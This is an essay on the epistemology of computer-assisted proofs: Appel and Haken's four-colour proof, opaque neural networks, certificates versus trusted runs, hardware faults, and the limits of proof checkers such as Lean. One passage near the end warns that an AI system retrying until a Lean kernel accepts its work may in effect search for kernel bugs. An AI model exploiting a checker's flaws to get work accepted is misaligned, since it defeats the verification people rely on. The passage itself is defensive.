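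The dependence can be very simple. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid as an instance of the calculation 7 × 9. The grid wouldn't pass the proof-length test, because the unaided proof of 7 × 9 = 63 is too short to improve on.

The original theory can't establish that a program is not running. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on the program, so the theory can't rule out that the pebble is simulating Alice. This has odd consequences for agents whose goals concern which programs run. For instance, an agent that cares only about its own experiences must treat its death as the worst possible outcome. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* revises the mathematics so that the theory can establish that a program is not running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change, but warned that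 a more detailed description of the world would then no longer guarantee a more informative verdict.

The tests disagree most about the encrypted run and the factors:

| Test | Pebble as Alice | Encrypted Alice, key lost | Stone with the factors | Machine that finds factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a record shorten the proof? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does an efficient decoder need the process? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
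| Does it tell an observer with limited time anything new? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it look different if the answer were different? | Not ruled out | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last test addresses why the numbers are there, but applying it already requires a hypothesis about how the physical world depends on mathematics. Kosoy's agents begin with a wide range of such hypotheses and use evidence to choose among them. Someone who found the stone would have to do the same. If weathering had carved 21 random digits, the chance of all of them being right would be 1 in 10^21, so the finder would have good reason to think that someone had calculated them.

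## Is a belief taken from a computer's output mathematical knowledge?

According to Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours seemed to be enough for any map on which countries with a common border have different colours. Appel and Haken proved in 1976 that four are enough, using a computer for part of the proof. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2025) reports that nobody has yet found a proof that a person could check without a computer. Philosophers therefore began to ask whether someone who believes the theorem because of a printout has mathematical knowledge, or only the kind of knowledge we get from a thermometer.

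Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with as few countries as possible. They listed small arrangements of countries, called configurations, and showed that such a map must contain at least one of them. Their program then showed that it can't contain any. For each configuration, the program checked that one could shrink it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and always adapt that colouring to the original map. To do this, it went through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around the configuration. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even if we ignore which colour is which.

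Duede and Davey put the number of configurations at 1,834. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, gives 1,936, probably because Appel and Haken shortened their list over time. The program ran for more than 1,000 hours, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. People also had to check about 10,000 other cases by hand, and Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this. Paulson remarks that people worried about mistakes in the program, but nobody seemed worried about mistakes in the hand checking.

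### Is running a program an experiment?

Knowledge is a priori if its support comes from reasoning alone. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the four-colour theorem is not a priori. Nobody can survey a month of machine operations the way a mathematician can survey an ordinary proof, so we need an extra premise, which Duede and Davey state as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." Only experience can support this premise, because it is about a piece of equipment. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical. In the terms used earlier, the printout supplies a record axiom, and the premise about reliability is our reason for accepting that axiom.

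Edward Swart replied in 1980 that all mathematical truths are a priori, however we arrive at them. But Tymoczko could agree that the theorem is a logical fact, because his argument was about what supports our belief in it. According to a summary by the Mathematical Association of America, Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

Tyler Burge gave a more direct answer in 1998, beginning with the role of memory in proofs. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may remember that she has already proved some lemma and carry on. She doesn't test her memory, and her proof contains no premise about how reliable her memory is. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers. Burge held that we are entitled to rely on memory in this way unless we have a reason for doubt, and that the resulting knowledge can still be a priori. He thought the same was true of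 Appel and Haken's computer, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster.

One difference between the two cases is that people do test computers. Duede and Davey accept that Appel and Haken had to run many tests, but argue that the tests only established that the machine could do their reasoning, and that the reasoning itself then supported the theorem. The tests are hard to separate from the support for the theorem, because someone who had never tested the machine would have had less right to believe the printout. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that on Burge's view, the support for a belief is empirical if any part of it is. So if the tests are part of the support for the theorem, Tymoczko was right that this support is empirical.

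Burge had argued that we can learn something a priori by being told it, but by 2011 he held that such knowledge is always partly empirical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that this is because we have to perceive the words. We also have to perceive a printout, so his later view seems to threaten his defence of Appel and Haken. A defender could answer that we have to perceive the symbols in a written proof too, and few people call Euclid's theorems empirical for that reason.

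This answer shows that computers did not introduce a new kind of dependence on the physical world, but it doesn't show that ordinary proofs are free of it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that mathematics had always been partly empirical. Human checking does fail. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, stood until Percy Heawood refuted it in 1890, according to Theorem of the Day, a website about famous theorems.

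Whether or not a belief taken from a computer's output is a priori, learning that the computer is faulty should make us less sure of it. Burge can accept this, since he holds that experience can undermine an a priori belief even though the belief doesn't rest on experience. Knowing what could have gone wrong is therefore more useful for deciding how much to rely on a result than knowing whether the belief is a priori.

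### When nobody understands the machine

Burge's defence assumes that Appel and Haken understood what their program was doing. At any moment they could in principle have said which configuration it was working on and how. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. They take two conditions for transparency from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. People must know the procedure the system follows and be able to see how the code carries it out.

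A trained neural network usually meets neither condition. Its designers know how they trained it, but not what method the finished network uses. Duede and Davey imagine a network that classifies graphs as four-colourable or not and has never made a mistake in testing. If it classifies all of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colourable, we have good inductive evidence that they are, but on Duede and Davey's view we have no a priori knowledge of it. (The real program had to check more than this, but that doesn't affect the argument.) They compare the network to Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. We might reasonably trust the genius's track record, but we wouldn't have a proof.

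Suppose the network makes no mistakes on 30,000 test graphs. We can then be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and errors were independent, the network would have about an 83% chance (0.9999^1834) of getting all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs right. This calculation also assumes that those graphs resemble the test graphs, although Appel and Haken chose them for special properties.

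But a transparent program isn't necessarily more reliable than an opaque one, because it can contain an unnoticed bug and the opaque one may have passed millions of tests. Transparency gives us a way to look for mistakes besides comparing outputs with answers we already know.

An opaque system can also produce something that people can check. Duede and Davey's example is the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three values in each direction, such that no three points sum to zero modulo 3. In 2023, researchers using a language model found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Each of the 130,816 pairs of points in the set would form a forbidden triple with exactly one other point, so people can verify the set by checking that it contains none of these other points, without knowing how the model found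 it.

For proofs that are too long for people to read, Duede and Davey suggest attaching a proof checker. The argument has four steps:

1. An opaque system writes out a supposed proof of X in a formal language.
2. A transparent program checks every line of it.
3. The program does what a human checker would do, so by Burge's argument its output gives us a priori knowledge that a correct proof exists.
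4. If X has a correct proof, X is true.

We can therefore have a priori knowledge of X even if nobody understands how the system found the proof or could ever read it. The four-colour theorem was an early success for formal checking. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the proof assistant Coq could check in full.

Every doubt about Burge's defence of Appel and Haken also applies to the third step, because running the checker is still a long physical process. The fourth step requires some confidence that the axioms prove only truths, as in the earlier case of the machines that searched for contradictions in PA. Mathematicians who rely on ordinary proofs already have that confidence, so the checker adds no new assumption at this step. The checker's great advantage is that we no longer have to trust the opaque system.

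### A run to trust and a certificate to check

A computation can support a mathematical statement either through the run itself, which readers must trust or repeat, or by producing a certificate that they can check without repeating the run. Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem relied on a run. The cap set and Cole's factors are certificates.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced in July 2026, is an especially clear certificate. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of a map, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first one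 everywhere.

The mathematician Terence Tao gives the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). If we write u for 1 + xy and v for 4 + 3xy, it turns (x, y, z) into (a, b, c), where

```
a = u³z + y²uv
b = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which anyone can confirm by working out nine derivatives and multiplying. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map could recover the point we started from. At the second of these points, for example, u and v are both −1/2, and

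- a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Finding the map was much harder. The three polynomials have degree at most seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant term had to be zero. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes from a similar count that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

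Levent Alpöge found the map, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, with the AI model Claude Fable. Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle and extended it to every dimension above three (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

A model's assertion is much weaker evidence for a mathematical claim than a certificate it produces that others can check. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the counterexample was discovered, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data predated the discovery. Anyone who relied on that answer would have been wrong, but a reader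 who can do arithmetic with fractions can use the three points to confirm that the conjecture is false.

A certificate can also give us no idea why a statement is true. Tao gives part of an explanation by building the map from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three different linear factors. Any one of these can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, which is why the map can send three points to the same place. But Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason why one step of the construction works.

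Certificates are harder to find for a claim that something doesn't exist. A projective plane of order 10 would be a system of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. A 111-by-111 table of zeros and ones could prove that such a plane existed. Clement Lam and colleagues searched for one on a supercomputer for about 2,000 hours and reported in 1989 that there isn't one. Lam expected that two or three undetected hardware errors had occurred during the search. He argued that they didn't matter, because the search would have found a plane from 24,675 different starting points, and a few errors could not have made it miss the plane from all of them.

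Curtis Bright and colleagues later used solvers for logical formulas to prove the same result in a form that other programs can check. In the process, they found inconsistencies in both Lam's search and an independent repetition from 2011. The result still held, but the two earlier searches had agreed even though both contained mistakes.

Such proofs can be enormous. Paulson mentions one about Pythagorean triples that takes up 200 terabytes. A computer reading a gigabyte a second would need more than two days to get through it. So a proof that anyone is free to inspect can still be useless to a person without a computer.

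### How a trusted run can go wrong

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes and found that his totals disagreed. He traced the problem to a new computer with Intel's Pentium processor. When the processor divided 1 by 824,633,702,441, the result was wrong from the tenth significant digit onwards. The processor looked up values in a table while dividing, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Intel estimated that about one in 9 billion random divisions would go wrong, and that an ordinary spreadsheet user would therefore meet an error once in 27,000 years, but Nicely's calculation involved a vast number of divisions.

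Running the calculation again on another Pentium would have produced the same wrong digits because the fault was in the design. The two calculators in an earlier example also shared a fault. Nicely found the Pentium's fault because he also had results from an older type of processor.

Individual chips can be faulty too. In 2021 engineers at Facebook described a processor that gave the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0, when it should be 156. The processor reported no error, and it did other calculations correctly. Google's engineers reported the same year that they found a few such processor cores in every several thousand machines. A 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found that 3.61 in 10,000 were faulty. At that rate, a calculation spread over 1,000 processors has about a 30% chance of using at least one that is faulty.

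The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project that tests numbers of the form 2^p − 1, has long planned for such errors. Roughly 2% of its first tests used to give a wrong result, so a second computer repeated each test with the data arranged differently, and the project compared the last 64 bits of the two final numbers. It checks a possible new prime with several programs on different kinds of hardware. In October 2024 a graphics processor in Dublin reported that 2^136,279,841 − 1, a number with 41 million digits, was probably prime. Another in San Antonio confirmed it the next day with a different test, and further checks followed.

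Since 2020 the project has avoided most of this repetition by producing certificates for its runs, using a method due to the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. The main part of the test takes a number x and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder on division by 2^p − 1. Suppose the tester reports the halfway result m and the final result y. To check both halves at once, someone picks a random number r, squares x^r · m only T/2 times, and sees whether the result is m^r · y. The two values must match if both halves are right, and will almost certainly differ if either half is wrong.

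The same trick applies to the new, shorter calculation. After eight rounds, the checker has to do only 1/256 (about 0.4%) of the original squarings. The checker's own computer could still fail, but it would have to fail in a way that made a wrong result look right.

### What a proof checker leaves to trust

In November 2026, an AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The proof has been formally checked, and human readers understand it. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d that take n bits as input and give a value between 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that if the value varies enough over random inputs, some single bit must have an influence of at least 1 divided by a polynomial in d, however large n is. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads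 of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

An earlier attempt shows how a human proof can fail at a step that a proof checker would have rejected. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof in 2019 but withdrew it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, according to an update to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

David Turturean found the new proof with a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence and a non-public Anthropic model. The proof assistant Lean checked the first version and two later improvements, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). Blanc, Docter and colleagues then worked through the argument and explained it in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), accepting weaker bounds to make the ideas clearer. Someone who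 follows their exposition knows the theorem in the traditional way, without needing to trust Lean, the AI system or any computer.

By contrast, the Lean file for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take 201 days, so anyone who believes the hypothesis because of that file is relying on the checker.

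Most of Lean's code does not need to be trusted, because its automated tools, and any AI system that uses them, have to turn their work into elementary steps that a much smaller program, called the kernel, checks. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. Coq's developers have reported finding about one critical bug a year in their own system. An AI system may be more likely than a person to come across such a bug, because if it keeps trying until the kernel accepts something, it is searching for flaws in the kernel as well as for proofs. The best protection is to run the finished proof through other kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

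Hardware faults are a smaller worry for a proof checker than for a search. If exactly one of the 17.4 million lines is invalid, and a random fault makes the computer accept one line without checking it properly, the chance that the fault hits the invalid line is 1 in 17.4 million. A fault anywhere else is harmless or makes the checker reject a valid step, which somebody will notice. But when a search finds nothing, a fault may have made it skip a case without leaving any sign.

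No checker can verify that the formal statement means what people intended. Davis (2018), in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*, shows how hard it can be to formalise a statement correctly, using a well-known puzzle about a bird that flies back and forth between two approaching trains. Davis had thirty years' practice at writing such formalisations and still spent some hours getting this one right. The words "flies back and forth" alone required two complicated axioms.

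Mathematical statements are usually easier to formalise, but they can still be formalised wrongly. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. One safeguard is to prove that a definition behaves as it should. The Isabelle check of the Jacobian counterexample uses a formal rule for differentiating polynomials, and Ramos and colleagues also prove that this rule gives the same derivatives as ordinary calculus.

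Lean's mathematical library contained a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it. That statement relies on the library's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function. Many other theorems use the same definitions, so someone would probably have noticed a serious mistake in them. A mathematician can read the statement and the definitions behind it in far less than 201 days. Somebody has to read them, because the other 17 million lines can't establish that the statement is the hypothesis Riemann had in mind.
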